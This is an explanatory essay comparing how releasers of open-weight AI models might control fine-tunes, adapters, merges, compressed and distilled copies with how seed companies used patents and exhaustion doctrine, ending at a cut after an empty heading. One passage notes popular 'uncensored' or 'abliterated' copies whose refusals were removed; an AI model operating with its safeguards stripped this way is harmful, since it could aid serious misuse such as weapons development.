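# Controlling the derivatives of released AI model weights, compared with patented seeds

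## How seeds and model weights multiply after release

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers (often billions) that the model learned in training. Anyone with a suitable machine can run the model using the weights and the architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers combine. People who download the weights can also change them and publish the result. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that some of these models fit on a personal device, and that there is no "kill switch", so a developer cannot recall a model once someone has downloaded it.

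In the 1990s, seed companies began to sell crops with patented traits. A farmer who grew such a crop harvested far more seed with the patented trait than the company had sold. The companies responded with patents, contracts and lawsuits, and worked on plants whose seed would not grow. A company or group that publishes weights (a releaser) may likewise want a say over the derivatives, meaning all the models that others make from the released one. How far it can use the seed companies' methods depends partly on how seeds and weights multiply.

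### Five ways to make a derivative

People make derivatives in five main ways, which keep anywhere from all of the original to none of it.

The most thorough way to modify a released model is a full fine-tune, which continues its training on new data, such as medical records or a company's support chats, and can change every weight. This produces a complete model of the same size that keeps most of what the original learned. It costs far less than training from scratch but still takes serious hardware. A common training method keeps two running averages for every weight it adjusts, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the memory needed for these as huge. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced a less demanding method, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, for which each separate fine-tune meant storing and running another 175 billion numbers. *When Models Meet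 Users* (2026), a study of user discussions, found that talk of fine-tuning centered on smaller models, which need less computing.

The cheaper method produces an adapter, a small file of added weights that changes the model's behaviour when someone loads the two together. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids, or matrices. A matrix W turns an incoming list of numbers x into an outgoing list Wx. The adapter leaves W frozen and adds a correction:

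h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The modifier chooses a small value for r, the adapter's rank. Training adjusts only A and B.

A typical matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter for this matrix has 131,072, or 0.8% of the original. For a square matrix of width d and an adapter of rank r, the share is 2r/d, so at a given rank the saving grows with the model. On GPT-3, *LoRA* reported 10,000 times fewer numbers to train than in a full fine-tune, and a third of the memory.

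Rank 16 is also typical in practice. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, read the settings of 7,051 public adapters for seven popular models and found a median rank of 16. The median adapter file for a model with 8 billion weights was 160 mebibytes. The model itself takes about 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, nearly a hundred times as much.

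The adapter file contains none of the original weights, but it is useless without them and usually needs exactly the right ones. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew 80 public adapters at random from two model families and checked each against a specified base model, and six passed. Of those that loaded, about two thirds belonged to a different base, such as an earlier version of the same model, and may work well with it. A modifier can also multiply out BA, add it to W and publish the sum as a whole model. The same change can therefore be distributed as a small file containing none of the releaser's work or as a large one consisting mostly of it.

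A merge arithmetically combines the weights of two or more models, usually fine-tunes of a common ancestor. The simplest kind averages each weight with its counterparts in the other models. Merging requires no training, so it costs roughly as much as a computer with enough memory to hold the parent models. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes a set of reasoning models produced by an evolutionary search over such merges. Because a merge takes weights from every parent, it may be subject to conditions set by several releasers.

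A compressed copy of a model keeps all its weights at lower precision. The usual technique, quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits, and going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. The basic methods need no training and little computing. People often run compressed copies instead of the official files. By April 2026, third parties' copies of the *Darwin Family* models, mostly compressed, had been downloaded about 63,600 times, compared with about 33,000 for the official files. The gap can be much wider. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page, the index of the largest model-sharing site, showed 117,000 downloads for a new DeepSeek model and 1.38 million for one outside group's compressed copy of it. Many users of a model may therefore never visit the page where its releaser posted the terms.

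The last kind of derivative is the distilled copy, a separate model trained to imitate the original's outputs. It contains none of the original's weights and, unlike an adapter, runs without them. Its maker pays for many answers from the original and for a training run, whose price depends on the new model's size. Distillation requires only the original's answers, so it also works on models with unreleased weights.

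### How many derivatives there are

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the fullest map of these families. It covers the records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, originals as well as derivatives. It identifies derivatives from tags in which uploaders name the parent model, and its study of licences uses 320,065 links between parent and child.

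One example is IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen of these were made directly from it, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. In general, most adapters and compressed copies have no descendants, and merges are rare. Model families continue mainly through fine-tunes, in some cases for nearly 40 generations. Licences often change from one generation to the next.

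The recorded links are best read as a minimum because they include only declared parentage. The map treats a derivative as an original if its uploader leaves out the parent tag, and it omits derivatives that stay on private machines.

By late October 2026 the site listed 3,192,960 public models, 72% more than Laufer and colleagues had found. I know of no equally recent sitewide count of derivatives alone, but there are figures for single families. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, which gave 151,448 derivatives for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 for Google's models. Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 derivatives a day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the autumn review, puts the Qwen total above 170,000, about what that rate would produce. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba claims more than 300,000, but that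 figure is for its whole "ecosystem" and may include derivatives on other sites.

Most uploaded models are rarely downloaded. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that 851,000 of the 1.88 million models in their data had reached 200 downloads, and that these accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. They also describe a new layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. One of these, a community group called lmstudio-community, was the most downloaded publisher of models created in the year to August 2025, with 16.4% of downloads. DeepSeek came second with 9.6%. A releaser who wanted to reach most users could start with a fairly short list of publishers.

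Some popular derivatives are the kind a cautious releaser would worry about. In late October, four of the thirty models on the first page of Hugging Face's trending list had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, words that modifiers use for copies whose refusals they have removed. Two of the four were versions of the new DeepSeek model. The uploader of one had last updated it ten days earlier, a day after DeepSeek last updated the original.

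### How a soybean passes on its trait

Glyphosate, a common weedkiller, kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need. The herbicide-tolerant soybean has an extra gene for a version of the enzyme that glyphosate does not block, so a farmer can spray the whole field and only the weeds die. Scientists inserted the gene into the soybean's DNA once, and the plant passes it on like any other gene. Soybean flowers mostly pollinate themselves, and in a pure-bred line both copies of the chromosome carry the gene, so nearly every bean in the harvest has the trait.

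Freeman Rosenzweig (2020), in *A Framework for Patent Exhaustion of Self-Replicating Technologies*, calls the seed the quintessential self-reproducing technology but notes that while self-pollinating inbred plants produce offspring genetically identical to the parent, hybrids do not. This gives growers of hybrid maize, but not soybean growers, a reason to buy new seed every year regardless of the law.

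Suppose each bean sown yields 40. A farmer who keeps one fortieth of the harvest as saved seed can sow the same field next spring and sell the rest. By doing this every year, the farmer can make one purchase last for years. A farmer with unlimited land who replanted everything would turn one sack into 40 after one season, 1,600 after two and 64,000 after three.

Growing a crop both uses the seed and produces more of it. This makes it hard to apply exhaustion, the rule that an authorised sale ends the right holder's control over further use or resale of the item sold. The rule lets buyers use what they bought but does not let them make copies. The US Supreme Court considered a farmer's replanting in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013).

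Unlike planting a seed, running a model doesn't make more copies of it. Running a model produces text or images, and someone has to copy the file separately. But passing a model on always means copying it, so a person who uploads a model still has it, whereas a farmer who gives a neighbour a sack of beans has one sack fewer.

### Where the two cases match and where they differ

| | Patented soybean seed | Released model weights | Match? |
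|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and speed of copying | A season's growing costs; each seed yields dozens | Bandwidth and disk space; minutes to hours | Both cheap next to the original research, but weights far cheaper and faster |
| Season and land | Copying needs both | Copying needs neither; fine-tuning needs computing time | No |
| Whether copies change | Hardly, without deliberate breeding | A plain copy is exact; modifiers change many copies on purpose and republish them | Only for plain copies |
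| How visible the user is | Crops stand in open fields, and buyers handle the harvest | A private copy gives no outward sign; published derivatives are visible, their parentage only if declared | Partly |
| Charge for the first copy | Yes | Usually none | No |
| Main aim of control | Revenue | Often preventing harm; sometimes credit or revenue | Often not |

The difference shown in the row on charging has practical consequences. A seed company invoices a named customer who will probably want next year's improved variety, and it can refuse to sell it to them. Someone who downloads free weights may owe the developer nothing and need nothing more from it. Hedlin reports that some open-weight developers struggle to raise capital because investors think less of a business whose product is free, so these developers may also lack the money to police derivatives.

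The most important difference is the purpose of control. Legislators and courts shaped seed law so that breeders could collect payment, and a system for collecting payment can tolerate some evasion. If nine farmers in ten pay, the company keeps nine tenths of its income, and damages from the tenth can make up the rest. A releaser who wants to keep a model from helping with a biological weapon cannot tolerate the same rate of evasion, since one person with a single copy stripped of its safeguards could do the damage, and money paid afterwards does not undo it. A method with a good record in the seed trade can therefore be nearly worthless for preventing misuse. The same method may work tolerably well for a releaser who mainly wants credit, or fees from large companies, because that releaser's position is closer to the seed company's.

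### Four legal tools

Four legal tools come up throughout the comparison.

- A patent lets its holder stop others, for a limited term, from making, using, selling, offering for sale or importing an invention.
- Copyright lets the author of an original work control who copies, adapts and distributes it, though it protects the expression and leaves the underlying ideas free.
- A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce between the people who made it, and as a rule against nobody else.
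- Trade secret law protects commercially valuable information against theft and breach of confidence for as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

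## Finding a legal right that covers the derivatives

To control other people's versions of a model, the releaser needs a legal right that those people infringe by making, sharing or using those versions. Seed companies had two such rights, a patent on the trait and a breeder's right in the plant variety, and both could cover plants the companies had never sold.

### Rights that follow the seed

Monsanto's US patents on glyphosate tolerance claimed the engineered DNA and plant cells containing it. Because the trait is inherited, a bean ten generations removed from the seed sold still falls within the claims. Leaving aside patent exhaustion, Monsanto had to find the DNA in a farmer's plants but did not have to trace the crop back to a particular bag of seed.

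Until 2001 it was unclear whether US breeders could rely on ordinary patents for seed-grown plants. Congress had passed two laws for plants, in 1930 and 1970, and the second let farmers save seed and let rival breeders work with a protected variety. In *J.E.M. Ag Supply v. Pioneer Hi-Bred* (2001), a dealer who had resold Pioneer's patented maize seed without permission argued that plants could be protected only under these laws. The Supreme Court rejected the argument 6–2. Breeders could therefore choose an ordinary patent, which is harder to get but has no exemption for saved seed.

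A 1998 EU directive explicitly covers later generations. A patent on biological material extends to anything propagated from it "in an identical or divergent form" that keeps the patented characteristics. A patent on DNA extends to any material in which the DNA is present and performs its function. The requirement that the DNA perform its function decided *Monsanto v. Cefetra* (2010). Monsanto had a European patent on the tolerance gene but none in Argentina, where farmers grew tolerant soya on a large scale. When traders shipped Argentine soy meal to the Netherlands, Monsanto found the DNA in the meal and sued. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Monsanto because a gene that protects a living plant from weedkiller does nothing in meal. It didn't matter that the gene had worked earlier in the plant, or that someone might extract it and make it work in another cell.

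A fine-tuned or compressed model would pass a test like this because the original's weights still function in it, but a report written by the model would fail, as the soy meal did.

Seed law also contains a right designed for derivatives. Under the early versions of the UPOV convention, the treaty on plant breeders' rights, anyone could breed from a protected variety and sell the result. A company could add one gene to a rival's best variety, or pick out a mutant, and sell it as its own. The 1991 version requires the first breeder's consent before anyone sells an "essentially derived variety". Such a variety meets three conditions:

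- It derives predominantly from the initial variety, directly or through another variety that does.
- It is clearly distinguishable from the initial variety.
- Apart from the differences that the act of derivation caused, it keeps the essential characteristics that come from the initial variety's genes.

Breeding still requires no permission. The right over essentially derived varieties belongs only to the breeder of the original variety, so someone who makes an essentially derived variety gets no such right over what others derive from it.

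Most fine-tunes would fit this definition well. If it applied to IBM's Granite 3.1, IBM would have a say over every descendant that still met the conditions, however many generations removed, while the developers of the models in between would have none. But the convention covers only plants, so anyone releasing model weights has to rely on more general laws.

### Whether US copyright protects weights

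Copyright is the obvious candidate because it arises without registration. However, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that it probably does not protect weights.

One obstacle to copyright in model weights is authorship. The US Copyright Office registers only what a human created, and it compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client instructing a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley apply the same comparison to training, where the developer selects the data and the method and an automated process then sets the billions of weights. They consider the developer's influence on the weights at least as abstract as a prompter's influence on a picture.

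The Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2026, leaving the human-authorship rule in place (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). The case is of limited help with weights because Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author of a picture, so the courts did not have to decide how much human guidance would be enough for copyright.

The other reason is that weights are functional. The US Copyright Act excludes any procedure, process, system or method of operation from protection, and weights are the part of a model that turns inputs into outputs.

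The best reply to the argument that weights are functional is that the Copyright Act protects computer programs, which it defines as instructions used in a computer to bring about a result. Weights arguably fit that definition, and a person who downloads them copies the whole file. Courts also protect object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, although hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is translated from something a programmer wrote, but weights are not translated from any human-written text.

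A model's function does not determine its exact weights. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values produce different weights with roughly equal ability, so a developer can argue that its weights are just one of many sets that could perform the same function. But this makes human authorship even harder to show, because chance, not a person, determined much of what function left open.

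A releaser might do better by pointing to the human choices in training. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting, although light and chemistry formed the image. Model developers similarly filter data, write sample answers and repeat the training until the model has the manner they want. But their choices show in how the model behaves, which is closer to function, whereas the photographer's choices are visible in the copyrighted image itself. Nor did any developer have the particular numbers in the weights in mind. The argument is probably strongest for a small fine-tune trained on examples that one person wrote, but then it would help the person who made the fine-tune rather than the original releaser.

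The remaining option is to treat the weights as a compilation of the training data. US law protects a compilation only for creative selection or arrangement, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that collecting whatever is available on the internet qualifies. Even if the dataset qualified, its selection is not recognisable in the weights after training.

Practising lawyers tend to agree. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) attributes trained weights to the training process rather than to human authorship. Anyone who released an American model would also have to apply for copyright registration before suing in the US. The Copyright Office would therefore assess the claim first, and its published policy suggests it would refuse.

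### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU copyright requires the author's own intellectual creation, which raises the same two problems of function and authorship. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* considers function the harder problem. The Court of Justice held in 2010 that an element is not original if its technical function dictates its expression, and a weight can only be expressed as a number. The article is less definite about authorship. High-level control of training might be enough, though the result is often unpredictable and hard to interpret. The point about random starting values applies here too.

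The EU has a separate database right, which requires substantial investment instead of creativity. For 15 years, it lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. Wolters Kluwer argues that a weights file could qualify, and that someone else's fine-tune would then count as reuse if it kept a substantial part of the original. This would be a true right over derivatives. Substantial new investment in changing the contents can start a new 15-year term.

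A weights file has to meet two conditions, and both look difficult. A database is a collection of independent items that people can access individually. Software can look up any single weight, but a weight means nothing without the others. Wolters Kluwer relies on a 2015 ruling in which the Court of Justice accepted that a topographical map could be a database, partly because data taken from it had value to third parties. Applying that ruling to weights is a generous reading, since a point on a map still means something when copied out on its own.

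The second condition is that the investment must go into obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. Since 2004 the Court has refused to count money spent on creating them. Developers spend heavily on training, but training is most naturally described as creating the weights. Wolters Kluwer suggests treating training as organising information already in the data, but admits that the requirement is hard to satisfy.

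Even a valid database right would help only some releasers, because the maker must be based in the EU. Mistral, a French company, could claim it, but Alibaba could not. In *CV-Online Latvia* (2021), the Court added that copying infringes the right only if it puts at risk the maker's chance of recovering its investment. A releaser that charges nothing for its weights would have trouble showing such a risk.

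The UK has a similar database right for makers based there. Its copyright act also has an unusual rule for works that a computer generated without a human author. Section 9(3) treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for the work as its author. That person could be a model developer, so the UK is perhaps the most promising place to claim copyright in weights. But the work must still be original, and in 2023 the Court of Appeal confirmed that this means the author's own intellectual creation, which is hard to reconcile with a work that has no human author. A government report has also proposed removing section 9(3), although it stays in force until Parliament acts, according to AIMultiple.

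### Trade secrets and patents

Publishing the weights ends any trade secret in them. In another Monsanto case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide data, the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty of confidence loses the property right in it. Restricting access may not protect the secret for long. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved, and copies were circulating publicly within about a week. A leaker may be liable, but the weights are no longer secret once they are public.

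Secrecy still protects whatever the releaser holds back, such as training data, training code and unreleased versions. Seed companies likewise sell hybrid maize but keep the inbred parent lines to themselves. In 1994 a US appeals court upheld a $46.7 million award to Pioneer against a rival that had used one of its secret lines. A model developer can do the equivalent by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access, whereas publishing the weights is like selling the parent lines.

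A patent remains enforceable after the invention is published, and the patent system requires publication. A patent on the weights themselves is unlikely, because a list of numbers is not a machine, a process or a manufactured thing, and a claim to exact values would not cover a model whose values had been changed by fine-tuning. An architecture is a better candidate. Copyright is unlikely to protect a model's overall design, but Chambers notes that a system or method embodying it may be patentable. Two US decisions from 2025 give some indication of which machine-learning inventions can be patented. In *Recentive v. Fox*, a federal appeals court rejected patents that merely applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, a Patent Office panel accepted the subject matter of a Google DeepMind application for a training method that helps a model learn new tasks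 without losing old ones.

A patent on an architecture would work much as the gene claim does. Anyone who ran a model with the claimed structure would be using the invention, whatever the weights were, so the patent could cover fine-tunes, merges, compressed copies and even a distilled copy with the same structure. But coverage would depend on a model's structure, not its descent. The patent would also cover a competitor's unrelated model built the same way, and it would miss a derivative whose maker had replaced the claimed part. Most open-weight models share published designs, so a releaser could usually patent only its own improvement.

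A patent on a training method covers people who train by that method, so someone who downloads the finished weights and fine-tunes them differently does not infringe it. US law also covers some imported products of a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) an appeals court limited this to physical goods, excluding information. Any of these patents would apply only in the countries that granted it, which was Monsanto's problem in Argentina.

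### Other people's works inside the weights

Several recent rulings on copyright and weights deal with the claim that the weights contain songs or pictures belonging to somebody else. They are easy to misread as support for releasers, whose claim is different.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, the Munich I Regional Court held that song lyrics fixed in a model's parameters are reproductions of those lyrics. The same court's later case against the music generator Suno raised the same point about music, according to KI Codex's *GEMA vs. the AI Titans (Suno.ai & OpenAI)*. GEMA, the German music collecting society, won most of that case too, on 31 July 2026. Suno had argued that its weights held only learned patterns and generalised features, JUVE Patent reports. For its evidence, GEMA entered simple prompts with the title, lyrics and style of six songs, repeated each one between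 4 and 176 times, and documented the closest matches. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), the court was satisfied that the songs were recognisable and held that it was enough for people to perceive them indirectly, through the generator. It ordered Suno to stop storing the works as parameters and to stop offering that model in Germany, PPC Land (2026) reports. Neither judgment is final. The Suno ruling was open to appeal, and the OpenAI case is before the Munich appeal court, according to Reed Smith (2026).

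The High Court in London reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* on 4 November 2025. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its main claims by trial because it had no evidence that Stability trained the image generator Stable Diffusion in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Its remaining claim was that Stability had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy", namely the model. According to CMS, the judge accepted that a model could be an "article" for this purpose but found that Stable Diffusion contained no copies of Getty's pictures. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t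 address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The difference lies partly in the evidence, since GEMA could get the model to output the songs, and partly in the legal question. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues on appeal that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy. If that argument succeeds, the claim could extend to many models trained abroad on unlicensed works, and presumably to derivatives that businesses bring into the UK.

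The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised it on 3 November 2026 in a case about Google's chatbot. He discussed the trained model itself but called the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, notes that the judges have yet to rule. US courts have not decided whether a model is a copy of what it memorised. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect them to find a copy only where a work is easy to extract.

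None of this gives the releaser a right over the derivatives. If anything, the Munich court's reasoning gives a songwriter a claim against people who copy or host a fine-tune that still contains the song, while the releaser may have no claim against them.

Henderson and Lemley raise the case of companies that create their own training data. A releaser could write a text, train its model until the model memorised it, and then argue that every copy of the weights contains a work the releaser owns. US courts would probably be wary of this argument. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), an appeals court declined to protect a short program in a printer cartridge, partly because rival cartridges needed it to work with the printer. A modifier could also try to remove the planted text by training the model further.

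### Which derivatives a copyright in weights would cover

If a court recognised copyright in a set of weights, how far the copyright extended would depend on how much of the protected work each derivative contained.

Copyright in the original weights would normally cover a full fine-tune, because the modifier begins by copying the whole file and training usually changes each number only slightly. Long retraining could leave little resemblance to the original, and whether the copyright still covered the model would then depend on how strong it was. If a court protected only the selection or arrangement of the numbers, only a near-exact copy might infringe.

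Compressed copies are easier to cover. Storing a weight in 4 bits limits it to 16 possible levels, but software can use a shared scale factor to recover an approximation of the original value. The result is a rougher version of the same work and would infringe just as a low-quality copy of a song would.

With a merge, different parents could have claims of different strength. Take two fine-tunes of an ancestor with weights W, one changed by D₁ and the other by D₂. Their average is

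W + (D₁ + D₂)/2

Averaging two fine-tunes of a common ancestor produces a merge that contains the ancestor's weights in full but only half of each fine-tune's changes. With ten fine-tunes, the share falls to a tenth. The ancestor's releaser would therefore have a good claim on the merge, while each fine-tune maker's claim would weaken as more models are merged.

An adapter shipped alone is harder to cover, because its file holds only the correction BA and none of W. In the US a derivative work must incorporate something protected from the original, and two appeals court rulings on video games reached different results. In *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992), the court found that a device that altered Nintendo games during play was not an infringing derivative work, because it incorporated no part of them in permanent form. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the same court held that a disc of new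 levels for *Duke Nukem* did infringe, although the level files contained none of the game's artwork. The game's story was protected, and the levels added new stories about its hero.

Adapters look more like the device in the first case. They depend on the base model and are trained to fit it, but weights have no characters or plot for an adapter to continue. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in *Sony v. Datel* (2024), holding that software did not infringe by changing values a game kept in memory without changing its code. The comparison is imperfect because those values were not the protected work, whereas the weights would be. Still, an adapter published alone would probably not be covered by the base model's copyright. If the same person added BA to W and uploaded the sum, the upload would be covered because it would contain the original weights.

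Copyright in a model's weights would almost certainly not cover a distilled copy. Its maker copies the original's behaviour, which copyright does not protect, but none of its weights. Lemley and Cooper report that US courts have rejected the argument that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, and the same reasoning would apply to a model trained on another model's answers. Whether anyone owns those answers is a separate question. A right modelled on the one over essentially derived plant varieties would not help either, because that right requires genetic descent from the original as well as resemblance.

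Some models are distilled from one model and fine-tuned from another. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six small models made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1 model. If copyright covered weights, Alibaba and Meta could claim those six as derivatives of their models. If another company had made them the same way, DeepSeek could not have claimed them as derivatives of R1.

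## What the releaser can still control after the first transfer

If a releaser does have a patent or copyright covering its weights, part of that right ends when somebody else lawfully acquires a copy. Exhaustion works in four steps:

1. The right holder, or someone with its permission, transfers a particular item to a new owner.
2. The right holder can no longer use a patent to control what the owner does with that item, or a copyright to stop its resale.
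3. Everyone who owns the item later has the same freedom.
4. None of them gains a right to make another one.

Courts therefore have to decide whether a person has used an item or made a new one. This is usually easy with a printer cartridge and much harder with a seed or a file.

### Conditions on a sale

A patent holder cannot avoid exhaustion by attaching conditions to a sale. Lexmark, a printer maker, sold toner cartridges at about 20% off to customers who signed a contract to use them once and pass the empties only to Lexmark. Other companies bought the empties anyway, bypassed the microchip that prevented refilling, and sold the refilled cartridges. In *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that Lexmark could not sue a refiller for patent infringement, even though the refiller knew about the restriction. Lexmark might still enforce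 the contract against its own customers, but the refiller had never signed it.

The Court reasoned that owning something gives people the right to use and resell it without the patent holder's permission. A patent only adds a power to stop them, and the seller cannot keep any of that power after a sale. The Court applied the same rule to cartridges that Lexmark had sold abroad.

A patent holder also cannot avoid exhaustion by patenting a method instead of a device. LG had licensed Intel to make and sell chips that used its patents, and had Intel warn customers that the licence did not cover computers combining those chips with other companies' parts. Quanta built such computers anyway. In *Quanta Computer, Inc., et al. v. LG Electronics, Inc* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Intel's authorised sales had exhausted LG's method patents, because the chips had no reasonable use except to carry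 out the patented methods and contained everything inventive about them. LG also argued that Quanta was "making" a new article, but the Court did not consider adding standard memory and wiring to be further making. It left open whether LG could claim damages for breach of contract.

Exhaustion doesn't depend on payment either. In *LifeScan v. Shasta* (2013), a federal appeals court applied it to blood-glucose meters that a company had given away in the hope of selling test strips. If a releaser gave away a model whose only use was to run its patented architecture, it probably could not use the patent to charge for each later use of that copy.

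Restrictions on a licence to manufacture are more durable. In the 1930s a group of companies that pooled their amplifier patents licensed about fifty manufacturers to make amplifiers for home radio, and gave others exclusive rights over cinema equipment. One of the fifty, American Transformer Company, made amplifiers for cinemas and sold them to General Talking Pictures. Both companies knew that the licence did not allow this. In *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), the Supreme Court held that both had infringed, as if American Transformer had never had a licence. Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that the buyer owned the amplifiers and that the companies' knowledge of their intended use could not make the transaction any less a sale.

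*Impression Products* kept the 1938 ruling but read it narrowly. A sale outside the manufacturer's licence does not exhaust the patent in the item sold, because the patent holder never authorised the sale. Any sale within the licence does, even if the licence requires the manufacturer to make each buyer sign a promise about use. The patent holder can therefore control what its licensees make and sell, but not what their customers do with a lawful purchase.

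### Bowman's late crop

Each year, Indiana farmer Vernon Bowman bought glyphosate-tolerant soybean seed for his first crop from a company affiliated with Monsanto. The licence allowed him to plant the seed for one season and sell the harvest, and he complied. He also planted a second crop late in the season, but he considered that crop too risky to justify the price of patented seed.

For that crop he bought ordinary commodity soybeans from a grain elevator, a business that buys farmers' harvests and resells them, mostly for food and animal feed. Most farmers nearby grew Monsanto's soybeans, so he could expect many of the beans to carry the trait. He planted them and sprayed the field with glyphosate, and a large share of the plants survived. He saved seed from the survivors for the next year's late crop, sometimes adding more beans from the elevator, and harvested eight crops this way.

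Monsanto sued, and the lower courts awarded it $84,456. Bowman relied on exhaustion. Monsanto had allowed local farmers to sell their harvest to the elevator, so he had bought the beans in an authorised sale. He argued that planting is the normal way to use a seed, and that Monsanto was asking for a special exception for products that reproduce.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Bowman in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that he was free to resell the beans, eat them or feed them to his animals. But by growing more of them he had made new copies of the patented article, and patent exhaustion had never covered making copies. In the Court's view, Bowman was the one asking for an exception to that rule. If planting counted as mere use, rival seed companies could multiply the seed and sell it, farmers would need to buy it only once, and a 20-year patent would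 protect a single sale. Ruling for Bowman would also have conflicted with the Court's earlier ruling for Pioneer, under which a patent holder can forbid farmers to save seed.

Bowman also argued that soybeans sprout by themselves, so the beans had made the copies. Kagan called this the "blame-the-bean defense" and rejected it because Bowman had controlled the copying through eight generations. He had picked beans likely to have the trait, killed the plants without it, saved the seed and chosen when to plant again.

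The decision did not depend on a contract. The Court said that exhaustion would not have protected Bowman in planting the seed he bought for his first crop either. He could plant that seed only because Monsanto had licensed him to. If Monsanto ever sold seed without an express licence, the farmer might reasonably claim an implied licence to grow one crop.

The Court limited its ruling to the situation before it. It did not decide cases where an article's self-replication "might occur outside the purchaser's control" or where replication is "a necessary but incidental step in using the item for another purpose".

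Wind-blown pollen is an example of replication outside anyone's control. A few weeks after *Bowman*, a federal appeals court dismissed a case by organic growers who feared being sued over such pollen, because Monsanto had assured them it would not sue over traces of its traits. For incidental replication, the Supreme Court pointed to a provision of the Copyright Act that lets the owner of a copy of a program make another copy if running the program requires it. Running an AI model involves this kind of copying because the computer reads the weights from a disk into memory. Uploading a model for other people resembles what Bowman did.

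### Whether *Bowman* went too far or not far enough

People who think the ruling is too broad tend to argue from the purpose of seeds. The Center for Food Safety, an American campaign group that supported Bowman in the Supreme Court, defended the old practice of saving seed and objected to treating patented seed as a special case. A buyer who may plant a seed but not its offspring has less freedom than the buyer of almost any other patented product. Patent infringement also does not require intent, so the ruling leaves some risk for a farmer who unknowingly grows a patented trait.

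In *Digital Exhaustion* (2011), the legal scholars Aaron Perzanowski and Jason Schultz had already questioned such a sharp line between using and copying in copyright law. They showed that courts had often let owners copy or alter what they had bought when ownership would otherwise have meant little. If patent law took the same approach, proof of copying alone would not decide a case. Bowman might still have lost, because his copies replaced seed he would otherwise have had to buy.

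The opposite complaint is that the Court decided too little. Companies also sell cell lines and engineered microbes that multiply, and the opinion gives them no test for deciding when replication is incidental. Freeman Rosenzweig's 2020 article offers a general framework for exhaustion in self-replicating technologies. BSA, a software trade group, told the Court that a ruling against Monsanto could encourage software piracy, but that too sweeping a ruling for Monsanto could make nuisance patent suits over software too easy to file.

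For models, the complaint that *Bowman* is too narrow is stronger. The ruling clearly covers someone who copies a patented product to distribute it. But every user of a model also copies it, because a computer makes a copy whenever it runs the model, and the ruling does not settle whether that copying would infringe a patent.

### The European rule for seed

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 98/44/EC* (1998) extends a patent to later generations of a plant, but sets two limits on that extension.

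Under Article 10, if the patent holder has put seed on the market in a member state, the patent does not cover what grows from it, as long as the multiplication "necessarily results from the application" for which the seed was sold. This exemption ends if someone uses the harvest for further propagation. A farmer can therefore grow and sell a crop, but this article alone does not allow them to replant it.

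Article 11 adds an exemption for farmers. When the patent holder sells seed to a farmer for agricultural use, the sale implies permission to replant the harvest on that farmer's own farm. The EU's regulation on plant varieties limits this to listed crops, including wheat, barley, potatoes and oilseed rape, and requires all but small farmers to pay the breeder a reduced fee. Bowman would probably have lost in Europe too, because soybeans aren't on the list and the elevator sold him beans for consumption rather than seed for planting. A parallel rule lets livestock farmers use protected animals on the farm but not run a commercial breeding business with them.

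A similar exemption for weights would let a company make as many copies and fine-tunes as it liked for its own use, but it would still need permission to publish them. No such exemption exists, so the company needs a licence that permits copying and fine-tuning even for its own use.

### Second-hand files

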